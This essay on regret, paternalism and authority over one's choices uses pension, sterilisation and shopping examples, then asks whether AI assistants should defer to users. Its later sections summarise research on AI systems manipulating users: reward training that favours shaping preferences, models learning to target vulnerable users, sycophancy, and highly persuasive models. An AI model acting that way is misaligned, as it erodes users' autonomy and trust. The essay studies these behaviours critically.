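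In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made it hard for them to cancel. It admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement set aside $1.5 billion for refunds, which went automatically to customers who had joined through the disputed pages and then hardly used the service. Low use is imperfect evidence that a customer never wanted to join, but it is based on her own behaviour rather than an official's opinion of what she should have bought.

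Sugden has no similar claim over the chilled drink. The shop told him nothing false, he could see what he was buying, and he could have walked past. If he regularly buys sweet drinks and needs a filling, other citizens may still want the companies that sell these drinks to help pay for dental care, perhaps through a tax on sugar. They could agree to this as a convenient way to share the cost, without claiming that advertisers are responsible for his taste.

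## Whether later regret undermines an earlier choice

Sugden may wish, in the dentist's chair, that he had walked past the sweet drinks, even though nobody deceived him into buying one. People also regret much more serious choices, and their regret can seem to show that someone should have stopped them. Börsch-Supan, Bucher-Koenen and colleagues (2018) reason in roughly this way about pensions in *Saving Regret*. They write that if procrastination or economic shocks are important causes of low retirement savings, most people will later regret how they saved, and policy-makers would be justified in intervening.

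Suppose Mark cashed in his pension at 25 to travel for a year, as he wanted, and at 65 he is short of money. The argument from regret is as follows.

1. At 25, Mark chose to cash in his pension.
2. At 65, he calmly and deeply wishes he hadn't.
3. So his choice was a mistake.
4. So it had no authority, and other people would have been right to prevent it.

The first two steps show only that Mark at 25 and Mark at 65 disagree. To reach the third, we have to add that the older man judges better. He may well, since he knows what it is like to be 65 and poor. But he may also have forgotten how much he enjoyed the trip, and he can't enjoy it again. Few people would say that Parfit's young Russian was wrong to be a socialist just because he regretted it as a middle-aged landowner. The fourth step needs support too, because people are often entitled to make their own mistakes.

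### What exactly Mark regrets

Mark might regret only the outcome. Perhaps he had good reason at 25 to expect a generous pension from a later employer, but the employer went bankrupt. He wishes he had the money now, but he can still think his decision was sensible given what he knew.

He might instead regret the decision. Perhaps he didn't notice that the pension company would keep a quarter of his savings as an exit charge, and he would have left the money alone if he had. In that case, the decision was a mistake by his own standards at the time, and it would have been one even if he had never found out about the charge.

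Or he might regret his former preference. He understood the charge and expected to be poor, but now thinks a year on beaches was a shallow thing to want. The argument then relies entirely on the claim that the older man judges better, because the younger one got nothing wrong by his own standards.

People can also be sorry about a choice without wishing, on balance, that they had chosen differently. Mark may miss the money and still be glad he went. If a survey asks him only whether he has regrets, his answer won't show whether he wishes he had chosen differently.

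### Regretting something as one's own

Whatever Mark regrets, his regret is poor evidence that the choice wasn't his. In "Moral Luck" (1976), the philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who sees the accident will wish it hadn't happened, but the driver will feel something a bystander can't, because he was driving. Williams called this agent-regret. He thought the driver's friends would be right to console him but would have doubts about him if he felt better too quickly.

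In Susan Wolf's version of the case, which Mason discusses in *Pitfalls of Being in the World*, the driver had neglected to have his brakes checked. Another driver was just as careless, but no child ran in front of him, and he doesn't feel the first driver's remorse. Wolf thinks the first driver would be lacking something if he told himself that his fault was small and that the death had nothing to do with him. He would be treating his real self as separate from everything he does in the world.

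If Mark feels agent-regret about his pension, he already regards cashing it in as something he did. This fits Sugden's account in *The opportunity criterion*, in which a responsible person treats her past actions as her own, whether or not she now wishes she had acted differently.

But agent-regret doesn't determine what Mark should lose. Mason reports that the philosopher Joseph Raz held that people can feel such regret when they are not responsible and fail to feel it when they are. Mason adds that someone can accept a duty to repair a harm without regarding the act as really hers.

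In *Regret Theory* (1982), Sugden and Graham Loomes modelled people who compare gambles partly by how much they would regret missing a better result. On this view, regret is one drawback to weigh among others, and a person may knowingly risk it.

### Being glad afterwards

Later gladness doesn't show that a choice was right, as Harman (2009) argues in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, so we shouldn't expect later regret to show that a choice was wrong. In her first example, she is deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film. She realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should. This reasoning seems good, but most people would reject it if a girl of 14 used it to decide to have a baby now. They would tell her to wait, even though she will love the child and be glad that he exists.

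We can't answer the girl by saying that her later gladness will be a delusion. As a mother, she may admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still not wish away the child she loves. Harman thinks this attitude is entirely reasonable. But she rejects a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, which holds that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and expect to be in no worse position to judge, you should have that preference now. The principle fails because the girl doesn't yet love anyone she would lose by waiting. She would also be glad if she waited and had a different child at 25, so her reasoning would support either choice.

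Harman makes the same point about parents who must decide whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. If they refuse it, they will probably love the deaf adult he becomes and not wish him different, and he may well not wish to be different either. Harman thinks they should choose the implant, though she accepts that this is controversial. Her objection to the inference depends only on the weaker claim that the parents' future gladness doesn't oblige them to refuse.

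In *The View from Here* (2013), R. Jay Wallace argues that a deep attachment to someone commits us to affirming whatever had to happen for that person to exist. A mother who conceived at 14 and loves her son therefore can't, on balance, regret conceiving him. But her love doesn't cancel the strong reasons she had at the time not to conceive. Bernard Williams had suggested that a painter who deserts his family might turn out to be justified if his art succeeds. Wallace disagrees, arguing that success may leave the painter unable to regret what he did but doesn't justify it.

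Harman leaves open whether, conversely, someone can reasonably regret a choice that was right. An example of Parfit's, which she uses for another purpose, seems to show that they can. Suppose that on Thursday a patient must choose between a very painful operation on Saturday and a less painful one on Sunday. She sensibly chooses Sunday. On Sunday morning she wishes she had chosen Saturday, because the operation would already be over, though she has learned nothing new since Thursday. If her wish is reasonable, as Harman believes, then she reasonably regrets the choice she ought to have made.

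Mark's regret may be partly like this. At 65 he can still spend money, but he has already had whatever pleasure he got from his trip. So he would have some reason to wish he had saved more, no matter how much he had saved.

People's later attitudes can still be evidence. Harman thinks expecting to be glad of a choice is usually a good reason to make it, because whatever makes it the better choice will also make the person glad. The reason fails if they will be glad only because of misleading evidence or love for a particular person, or because they can no longer identify with who they would otherwise have been. None of these problems affects Mark's regret about the exit charge, but the last may affect his contempt for the young man who liked beaches.

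How much reason Mark has for regret may also depend on what he does next. In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Kauppinen imagines Jerry, a lawyer who nearly ruined his life by drinking and now has two equally attractive job offers, one of which involves helping young people who struggle with addiction. If he takes that job, he can use what he learned in his worst years, which gives him reason to feel a little better about them, even though it doesn't make his drinking any wiser.

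### When the choice changes the chooser

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) makes it harder to say whether a later self judges better. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned in any other way, and that some change what people value most. She thinks becoming a parent can do both. After her child is born, a woman knows what parenthood is like for her, which is a reason to trust her judgement more than before. But she is also judging by new values, which aren't better just because they are newer.

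In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) denies that parenthood is impossible to imagine in advance. She argues that even if it were, a woman could rely on what parents tell her. She considers the objection that parents will be thinking of how glad they are that their own children exist. An undecided woman might therefore learn more by asking parents what they do all day and what they gave up than whether they are glad.

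Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, proposes that a person should decide by taking a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. He imagines someone who loves spending time with close friends and helping to run an evening club for disabled adults, but would care more about being a parent after adopting a child.

Call this person Ruth, and suppose that she values her present life (A) at 8 and adopting (B) at 5. If she doesn't adopt, her friends will gradually move away, and her later self will value that life at only 2. If she does adopt, her later self will value being a parent at 6. Leaving aside her past selves, let w be the weight on her present self and 1 − w the weight on her later self. Then

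A scores 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w,

B scores 5w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − w.

The two options are equal when 7w = 4, so w = 4/7, or about 0.57. Ruth should keep her present life if she gives her present self more weight than that, and adopt if she gives it less. With equal weights, adopting scores 5.5 and keeping her present life scores 5.

This calculation also assumes that both selves measure value on the same scale. If one point on the later self's scale is worth two on the earlier self's, the scores are equal at w = 8/11, or about 0.73. A weight of 0.6 would then favour adopting, whereas before it favoured Ruth's present life.

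Pettigrew leaves open what the weights should be. Ruth could set them herself, but her opinion about the right weights may change along with her other values. She might think 0.8 sensible at 30 but selfish at 50. Weighting every year of her life equally would not be neutral either. If her present self counted for one year and her later self for forty, w would be 1/41, and the result would depend almost entirely on her future values.

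It is hard to see why anyone else should set the weight w for her. An official who set it at one half would appear to favour neither self, but would in effect have chosen adoption. Sugden's approach doesn't need a weight, because each self decides what to do when its turn comes. This gives Ruth authority over the decision now, but it helps her later self less, since she can't go back and adopt at 30. Ruth has good reason to think about that 2 before she decides, and a friend could reasonably bring it up.

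Pettigrew also describes a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make someone adopt a child when they are firmly against it. The new parent comes to love the child and is happy about the interference when they learn of it. The interference therefore passes Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" test, a problem that Pettigrew credits to Paul and Sunstein. If the parent's later happiness can't justify the manipulation, it is hard to see how Mark's later regret could by itself have justified stopping him.

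### What older people say about their savings

Saving is a good test of the argument from regret, because researchers have asked people about their regrets and looked for the causes. Börsch-Supan and colleagues asked 1,590 Americans aged 60 to 79 whether they would save differently if they could live their lives again, and 63.6 per cent said they would have saved more. The researchers then asked them what they would have spent less on, and let anyone who couldn't name anything change their answer, which reduced the figure to 58.5 per cent. Only 1.7 per cent would have saved less.

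Measures of procrastination and related traits explained only 1.6 per cent of the variation in saving regret. *Saving Regret and Procrastination* (Boersch-Supan, Bucher-Koenen and colleagues, 2022), the published version of this research, reports that people with such traits had saving regret about as often as people without them. If people mainly regretted having put off saving, procrastinators should have had more regrets than others.

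Luck seems to matter more. Among people who reported a negative financial shock, such as unemployment or illness that limited their work, and no positive one, 73.4 per cent wished they had saved more. Among those who reported a positive shock, such as an inheritance or unexpectedly good investments, and no negative one, 36.2 per cent did.

These results don't rule out mistakes. The questions about procrastination didn't separate people well, since 77 per cent gave the same answer, "some of the time", when asked if they put off things they should do. People who are short of money may be more likely to remember a shock that explains it. Some may also have understood too little about money when they were younger. Of those with very low financial literacy, 81 per cent had saving regret, compared with 44.6 per cent of those with high or very high literacy.

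But even among people who thought they had more than enough for their future needs, about 31 per cent wished they had saved more. Börsch-Supan and colleagues conclude that many people regret choices that were good given what they knew at the time.

In Singapore, workers and their employers must together put about 37 per cent of earnings into a national fund. Yet *Saving Regret* (Börsch-Supan, Hurd and Rohwedder, 2024) found that 46 per cent of older Singaporeans wished they had saved more, compared with 54 per cent of older Americans. Among people who had suffered no shocks, the shares were almost the same in both countries.

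Rohwedder, Hurd and Börsch-Supan (2026), in *Self-assessed Life-Cycle Saving Behavior in the U.S. and Singapore*, conclude that compulsory saving seems to soften the effect of shocks in Singapore, but households remain vulnerable because they have little opportunity to pool risks. If so, better insurance against unemployment and illness might prevent more regret than making everyone save more, and it would also help people whose earlier choices were sensible.

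### Regret after sterilisation

Sterilisation is a harder case than saving, because it is difficult to reverse. Danvers and Evans (2022), in *Risk of Sterilization Regret and Age*, studied 1,549 American women who had been sterilised. They counted a woman as regretting the operation if she had already had it reversed or definitely wanted to. By this strict measure, 10.2 per cent regretted it overall. The figure was 12.6 per cent for women sterilised between the ages of 21 and 30, and 6.7 per cent for those sterilised later.

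The gap between the age groups may exaggerate the effect of operating early. After Danvers and Evans adjusted for other differences, including the number of children a woman had, only her age at the interview was still clearly related to regret, with older women reporting less.

An earlier American study, *Poststerilization regret*, followed women for up to 14 years and also found more regret among those sterilised at 30 or younger. Regret was lowest, at 6.3 per cent, among women who had never given birth. This might surprise doctors who are especially reluctant to sterilise childless women, although the childless women who managed to get the operation may have been unusually sure of what they wanted.

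Suppose a law banned the operation before age 31. Going by Danvers and Evans's figures, out of every 100 younger women who would have had it, 87 would be denied an operation they would not have regretted. The law might not prevent regret among the other 13 either. If waiting lowered the younger women's rate of regret to that of the older women, the law would prevent about six cases in every 100. These surveys also include only women who had the operation, so they don't show how many women regretted having to wait because a doctor had turned them away.

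### Cooling-off periods, warnings and bans

A cooling-off period lets people change their minds soon after they choose. In Britain, for example, someone who buys goods online can usually cancel within 14 days of receiving them. Such a rule is useful only if excitement or sales pressure fades within that time and the seller can take the goods back fairly cheaply. But the rule doesn't assume that the calmer customer judges better, because she is free to keep what she bought. Sugden can support it for the same reason he would let Jane switch dinners, provided customers are willing to pay any price increase it causes.

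A compulsory wait *before* a choice is harder to justify, since it stops people from acting today. Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, generally won't pay for a sterilisation until 30 days after the patient signs a consent form. Officials introduced waiting periods in the 1970s, after doctors had sterilised poor women without proper consent. A wait gives a woman time to get away from a doctor who is pressuring her. It is much less likely to prevent regret that comes ten years later, perhaps after she has met a new partner.

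Waiting can also harm someone who already knows what she wants. In *One-Year Follow-up of Women With Unfulfilled Postpartum Sterilization Requests* (2010), Andrea Thurman and Teresa Janecek followed women who had asked for sterilisation after giving birth but had not received it. Nearly half were pregnant again within a year, though the waiting rule was not the only reason they had missed the operation.

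Warnings are much easier to defend. According to the Reproductive Health Access Project's *Tubal Sterilization Regrets*, some people considering sterilisation may not know enough about long-lasting, reversible contraceptives. A doctor can explain these and add that about one in eight women who had the operation in their twenties came to regret it, and about seven in eight did not. Danvers and Evans recommend telling patients how unpredictable their future wishes are, but say that age alone must not be a barrier.

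Anyone who wants to delay a person's choice has to show that waiting is likely to improve the decision, perhaps because a drug will wear off or test results will arrive, and that it won't burden the person too much. A ban requires much stronger evidence. Suppose that 95 out of 100 people who buy a certain investment regret it because they misunderstood the charges, and that clearer explanations have not helped. Citizens might reasonably agree to ban it, especially if the other five could easily put their money elsewhere. But if the 95 had understood the charges and later came to want different things, the same rate of regret would not show that they had been wrong to buy.

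Mark's fellow citizens might still want to lock part of everyone's pension until retirement, because old people need an income and taxpayers may otherwise have to provide it. Those reasons would apply equally to a man who spent his whole pension at 25 and never regretted it.

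## Whether an AI assistant may treat its users this way

Mark's fellow citizens can spend years debating whether to lock his pension. An AI assistant that shops for someone and can charge her card has to make or refuse a purchase within seconds. Its developer decides beforehand how it will respond, often for millions of people and without asking them to vote.

The developer has to decide whether the assistant may defer to what a user chooses now, even if she chose differently before. This question of authority is separate from the question of liability, which is whether the developer may then leave her with the cost. For example, a developer could let people buy whatever they ask for and still owe some of them a refund.

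### An order at 1 a.m.

On Sunday afternoon, Nadia tells her shopping agent to refuse any purchase she asks for after midnight. At 1 a.m. on Tuesday she asks it to order a pair of boots for £180. She has learned nothing new about the boots or her finances since Sunday. The agent could respond in at least four ways.

| What the agent does | What Nadia can do at 1 a.m. | What Sugden's account implies |
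|---|---|---|
| Obeys the latest instruction | Buy the boots or go without | At least as good as any alternative, since every option stays open |
| Keeps Sunday's rule | Go without, or buy the boots herself | Never better, and worse if the agent is her only way to pay |
| Holds the order until 9 a.m. | Wait, or buy the boots herself | Never better, and worse if the boots may sell out |
| Follows a choice she made in advance about such conflicts | Whatever she allowed herself | The chance to make that choice adds nothing |

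In Sugden's view, both instructions are Nadia's own, but the decision about the boots is hers to make on Tuesday. As a responsible agent, she may use willpower to stick to Sunday's resolution, but she would see no value in having the assistant hold her to it.

Sugden might still allow a developer to offer the midnight rule. He is concerned with limits that the law enforces, and no law stops Nadia from buying the boots herself on the shop's website. If she can do that in two minutes, the agent's refusal is a small inconvenience that she can get around on her own. If the agent has the only copy of her card details, the refusal is harder to get around, because she depends on the agent to give them to her.

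Keeping Sunday's rule also requires the agent to interpret it. Nadia may have been thinking of clothes when she made it. If at 1 a.m. she wants a train ticket to visit her father, who has just gone into hospital, a refusal would probably go against what she wanted on Sunday too. The agent can avoid most such mistakes by reminding her of the rule and asking whether she wants to go ahead. Sugden can accept a reminder, because it removes nothing from her opportunity set. But it would protect her little if she made the rule because she expected to dismiss reminders.

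Delay leaves the final decision to Nadia in the morning, but it can be expensive. Suppose the price rises to £220 at 2 a.m. and returning the boots would cost £6. If the agent waits, Nadia pays £40 more if she still wants them at nine. If it orders now and asks her at nine whether to return them, she loses £6 if she no longer wants them. Let q be the chance that she will still want them. Waiting has an expected cost of 40q and ordering has an expected cost of 6(1 − q). These are equal when q = 6/46, or about 0.13, so ordering is cheaper unless she is more than about 87% likely to change her mind. This assumes that she will actually send the boots back, which she may fail to do, just as people fail to cancel subscriptions they no longer want.

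The agent could instead have asked Nadia on Sunday what it should do if she tried to shop at night. That is better than guessing, but it isn't neutral, because at 1 a.m. she may no longer want Sunday's rule to apply. The developer can make this less one-sided by letting her change the rule whenever she likes, with each change taking effect the following day. At 1 a.m. she still couldn't buy the boots, but she could lift the rule for Wednesday night. The rule could also lapse after a month unless she renews it, like the time limit on a gambler's self-exclusion.

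I think this last arrangement is the best of the four for anyone who asks for it, and that obeying the latest instruction is the best default for everyone else. Sugden's account supports the default, but it supports the arrangement only with the amendment he has said he might need for people who want outside constraints.

### Why an assistant should usually defer

If Nadia had never made a rule, the agent would have little reason to question an order for boots. It doesn't know whether she has had a hard week or has wanted boots for a year, and she doesn't have to tell it. Being asked to explain every late purchase would be irritating and, for many people, humiliating.

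A designer who tried to infer Nadia's true preferences from her record, instead of asking her, would face the difficulties with latent preferences again in computational form. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that behaviour alone can't separate a person's preferences from her errors. Nadia's purchases fit the theory that she is trying to get what she wants and making mistakes, but they also fit the absurd theory that she is consistently trying to get what she doesn't want. Preferring simpler theories doesn't remove the problem. An agent that overruled Nadia based on her data would therefore depend on someone else's assumptions about her errors.

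The number of users also matters. A friend who talks Nadia out of the boots affects one person, and she can find another friend. If a developer decides that night-time purchases are mistakes, its agent may refuse millions of people on the same night, including nurses who have just finished a shift. The developer also doesn't have to face an election, as a legislator who did this would.

These are good reasons to defer, but they assume that Nadia made her choice more or less independently of the agent. That is usually a fair assumption for an ordinary shop, where she spends a few minutes.

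### How an assistant differs from a shop

Shoppers expect a shop to praise its boots, but Nadia may expect her assistant to tell her that they leak, because advising her is part of its job. If the assistant's developer earns a 5 per cent commission, it makes £9 from the sale, and Nadia has reason to ask whether the assistant would have given the same advice without the commission.

An assistant may also keep a record of what Nadia tells it. The café owner who stocked up on crab predicted what crowds do in warm weather, but Nadia's agent might have months of her messages, from which its developer could predict when she finds it hard to say no. Sunday's rule is useful to a seller because it identifies the hour when she trusts herself least. Lyons and Sugden already object to firms that knowingly exploit people whose ability to judge a deal is visibly impaired, and an assistant can make much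 more of that impairment visible.

The assistant also acts for Nadia. Traditional welfare economics assumes that the person who chooses is also the person whose welfare is at stake. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) describes how an AI delegate separates the two. Perrier writes the gap as D = U − W, where U is the delegate's objective and W is the welfare of the person it acts for, measured on the same scale. Sugden's defence of unconsidered preferences applies if Nadia picks brown boots on a whim of her own, but not if the assistant picks them because its training favoured a particular seller, since that satisfies nobody's whim.

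An AI assistant can also change what a user wants. Advertisers try this too, but they can't hold a private conversation with every customer and adjust it to her replies. Perrier holds that satisfying a preference someone else induced is not equivalent to satisfying one a person formed herself. Stated that generally, the principle would condemn most good teaching and even the smell of cinnamon buns, since both can change what people want. We need to know when an assistant would have a reason to influence people, and which kinds of influence are objectionable.

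### When the assistant can change the preference

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a user very like Nadia. Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. If the developer trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, it might do better by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

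Their model shows how such a result can arise without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train AI systems with a reward function, a rule that gives each action and its result a score, and the training favours behaviour with a high total. The usual method assumes that one fixed function represents what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on θ, the user's state of mind at the time, including her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. Each action can change both the state of the world and θ. The total score of a series of steps is

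R(θ; step 1) + R(θ; step 2) + … + R(θ; last step),

and the developer has to decide which θ to use for each step.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking such material and scores the first showing −100. That showing turns him into a believer, and he then scores each further showing +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. Suppose doing nothing always scores 0 and there are ten steps.

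| Whose scores count | Total for showing conspiracy theories every time | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + (9 × 100) = 800 | Showing them |
| Bob's at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | Showing them |
| Bob's at the start | 10 × (−100) = −1,000 | Leaving him alone |

Scoring by Bob's original preferences looks safe here only because he started out as a sceptic. If he had started as a believer, the same method would have favoured keeping him one, and winning him back if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Training a system to look only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either, because it could still favour clickbait, which gets an immediate click even if it later makes people distrust the site.

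Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for choosing the scores. The most cautious lets the system act only if Bob, in every state of mind he could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as having no system at all. No action meets this test in both of Bob's states of mind, so the system must do nothing. Sugden's dominance rule also takes account of every preference a person might have, but it applies to the options a person has, while the cautious standard applies to what happens. For example, if an assistant gave Joe access to the lottery, with freedom to buy and resell, happy Joe would rather it hadn't. The assistant would therefore fail the cautious standard, even though Sugden defends giving Joe this freedom.

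The numbers also can't show whether an influence is bad. The table would be the same if the assistant recommended string quartets instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob found them dull at first but came to love them. Few people would object to those recommendations if the assistant was open about them. Carroll and colleagues accept that we can't get this judgement from the mathematics and have to make it ourselves. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

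A later experiment suggests that the problem also arises outside toy examples. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to get it by manipulation. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while treating the rest normally. Real people may respond differently from simulated ones, but the result suggests that checking only an assistant's average behaviour could miss manipulation of a small group of users.

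Sugden's account offers little guidance on Bob, the believer. He wants what he watches and can stop watching, and the system may not have presented anything to him as fact. Lyons and Sugden's rules already covered the gradual shaping of taste less well than any other influence. That gap was tolerable for drinks advertisements, which reach everyone in much the same form, but it is much harder to accept when the same system shapes a person's wants and then uses them to justify its actions.

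### Standards for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI assistant should aim to meet standards suited to its role rather than match its user's preferences. They argue that preferences change, depend on context and are often incomplete, so it is unclear what matching them would mean for an assistant that helps with many parts of someone's life. In their view, a narrow tool should meet the standards of its task, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards, which should promote mutual benefit and limit harm.

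Suppose Nadia had a human assistant and told him on Sunday not to let her shop at night. If she then called at 1 a.m. to order boots, a good assistant would remind her of that instruction. If she insisted, he would probably order them, unless she had told him to expect this and hold firm. He wouldn't need to know which request reflected the real Nadia, just as a waiter who corrects a misread menu doesn't need a theory of what is good for the diner. He also wouldn't try to talk her into wanting boots.

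Standards that people agree on have much in common with Sugden's contractarian approach. But the assistant's role also gives a reason, missing from Sugden's criterion, to object to how an assistant influences someone even when she keeps every option she had before. For example, an adviser who manipulates his client has failed in his role even if she can still buy everything she could before.

The weakness of role-based standards is that people disagree about what a good assistant does. Some expect a secretary who carries out instructions, others a coach who reminds them of their goals. A doctor, a bartender and a personal shopper have different duties when a customer contradicts herself, and a general assistant may take on all three roles in one evening. It is also hard to agree on standards when the developer writes them and users can only accept them or leave. Letting Nadia say which kind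 of assistant she wants would settle some of these disagreements, and it would suit role-based standards better than looking for one ideal for everybody.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, go further. They object that a preference ranking does not distinguish a person's values from impulse purchases, social pressure and addiction. They argue that AI systems should represent values in a form that lets them tell enduring values from fleeting preferences, and recognise changes in values that a person would endorse on reflection. In one of their examples, an assistant learns that a user who asks about health wants "vitality and joy" rather than the longest possible life.

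That assistant seems helpful because it clarifies what the user meant before advising him. It would be different if it refused Nadia's request for boots because it classed her wish as fleeting. Jane's wish for chicken was also fleeting, but chicken was still the dinner she wanted. Edelman and colleagues are right that nobody can tell an addiction from a value by looking at a record of clicks, and a developer can't do it by studying the record more closely, so the distinction is most useful as something to ask the user about.

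### What the developers have written

Two of the largest AI developers have published accounts of how they want their assistants to behave. Neither account includes a case quite like Nadia's, but both contain guidance relevant to it.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* lists autonomy and wellbeing among the things its assistant, Claude, should consider. It asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should try to do it the user's way. Claude should also give appropriate weight to people's long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic. Anthropic admits that balancing users' autonomy against their wellbeing is difficult, and generally prefers judgement to fixed rules.

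The company's standard for reliance on Claude is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if he has told Claude that he wants to improve. The standard therefore gives an earlier statement some weight against a later request, more than Sugden would give it. In Nadia's case, it seems to favour reminding her of Sunday and then doing as she asks.

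OpenAI relies more on an order of authority. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, the blogger thezvi writes that at the same level of authority, explicit instructions override implicit ones, and after that later instructions override earlier ones. Both of Nadia's instructions are explicit, so Tuesday's would take precedence. But according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added principles in September 2025 for agents that act in the world. An agent should stay within a scope agreed with the user, including how much it may spend, and should prefer reversible steps. Nadia could argue that Sunday's rule set the scope. The preference for reversible steps would favour ordering boots she can return, or waiting if she can't.

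The two companies also approach manipulation differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to not letting its models be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". This commitment is mainly about what people may do with the models. A section added in October 2025 covers the assistant's own relationship with the user, and discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on it. OpenAI's summaries of its December 2025 and August 2026 updates don't mention any change to the commitment on manipulation. Anthropic treats manipulation largely as a matter of Claude's own conduct. It groups manipulation with flattery, fostering isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns, and wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is.

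Anthropic's wording is closer to Bob's case, because it covers an assistant that a user willingly returns to but doesn't serve him well. OpenAI's guidance is closer to Nadia's, because it addresses spending and conflicting orders. Both depend on training that may not work, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always behave as the company intends. Both companies also earn money when people use their assistants more.

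### What happens when people use assistants

Research from the past two years bears on whether these worries are realistic. But reports of this research often confuse evidence that an assistant changes people's choices with evidence that it should refuse the choices they make.

Sycophancy, the tendency of an assistant to tell users what they want to hear, is the best-studied problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models approved of what users had done about 50 per cent more often than human respondents did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In one of their two experiments, about 800 participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were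 right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

This mostly counts against an assistant that shapes the choice it defers to. If a man decides not to apologise to his sister after an assistant has praised him for an hour, the praise partly explains his decision. The experiment doesn't show that an assistant should overrule a man who has decided on his own not to apologise, but it does count against a developer treating users' ratings as instructions. Participants liked the flattering model better, so following their ratings would mean supplying more flattery. But they were not choosing between a model labelled flattering and one labelled frank. If someone knowingly chose the flattering one, Sugden would have no objection.

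OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update flattered people excessively, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its combined changes had weakened what kept sycophancy in check.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious effects in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They used an automated, privacy-preserving method to find conversations that risked distorting someone's beliefs, replacing their value judgements or leading them to act against their own values. The potential for severe harm of this kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and was more common when people discussed relationships or how to live. The assistant sometimes encouraged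 people's belief that others were persecuting them, or wrote whole messages to partners or relatives that people seemed to send unchanged.

Users rated these risky conversations higher than other conversations. But when there were signs that people had acted on the assistant's judgements or sent messages it had written, they gave lower ratings than usual, and some told the assistant that they should have trusted their own intuition. People who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

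Those expressions of regret don't prove that the earlier choices were wrong, for the same reasons that Mark's didn't. But someone who says that a message didn't sound like her is complaining that it wasn't her own, and about the help she received, whereas Mark complained about being short of money. These complaints also count a little against simple deference, because many of these people had asked the assistant to decide for them or to write the message. Obeying such a request in full can leave a person with less of a choice to defer to next time. Before drafting anything, the assistant might do better to ask what she wants her sister to understand. The study is limited because it covered only what people typed and several of its authors worked at Anthropic, and a rate below one in a thousand could still mean a large number of people.

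Evidence about engagement comes from social media, where the system selects what to show and then counts clicks. In 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about posts the platform's algorithm selected for them and the latest posts from accounts they followed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2025). Among the political posts, 62 per cent of those the algorithm selected expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent of the latest posts. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political selection, although they slightly preferred its selection overall.

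This is evidence against treating a click as a considered request. It doesn't support refusing what a user explicitly asks for, and Milli and colleagues in fact found that the platform neglected explicit requests. They also tested a ranking based on what users said they wanted. It reduced angry and hostile posts but may also have shown people more posts from their own side, so following stated preferences has drawbacks too.

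Studies of persuasion are the clearest example of findings that concern only influence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

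Sellers have often excused themselves by saying that people can easily resist mere talk, and these results remove that excuse. They don't show that the people who gave money were mistaken, or that a charity should return it, since a person may give because an assistant told her something true and important. But an assistant that can raise donations this effectively could probably also sell boots, and its deference to Nadia's order would mean little if it had spent the evening trying to get her to place it.

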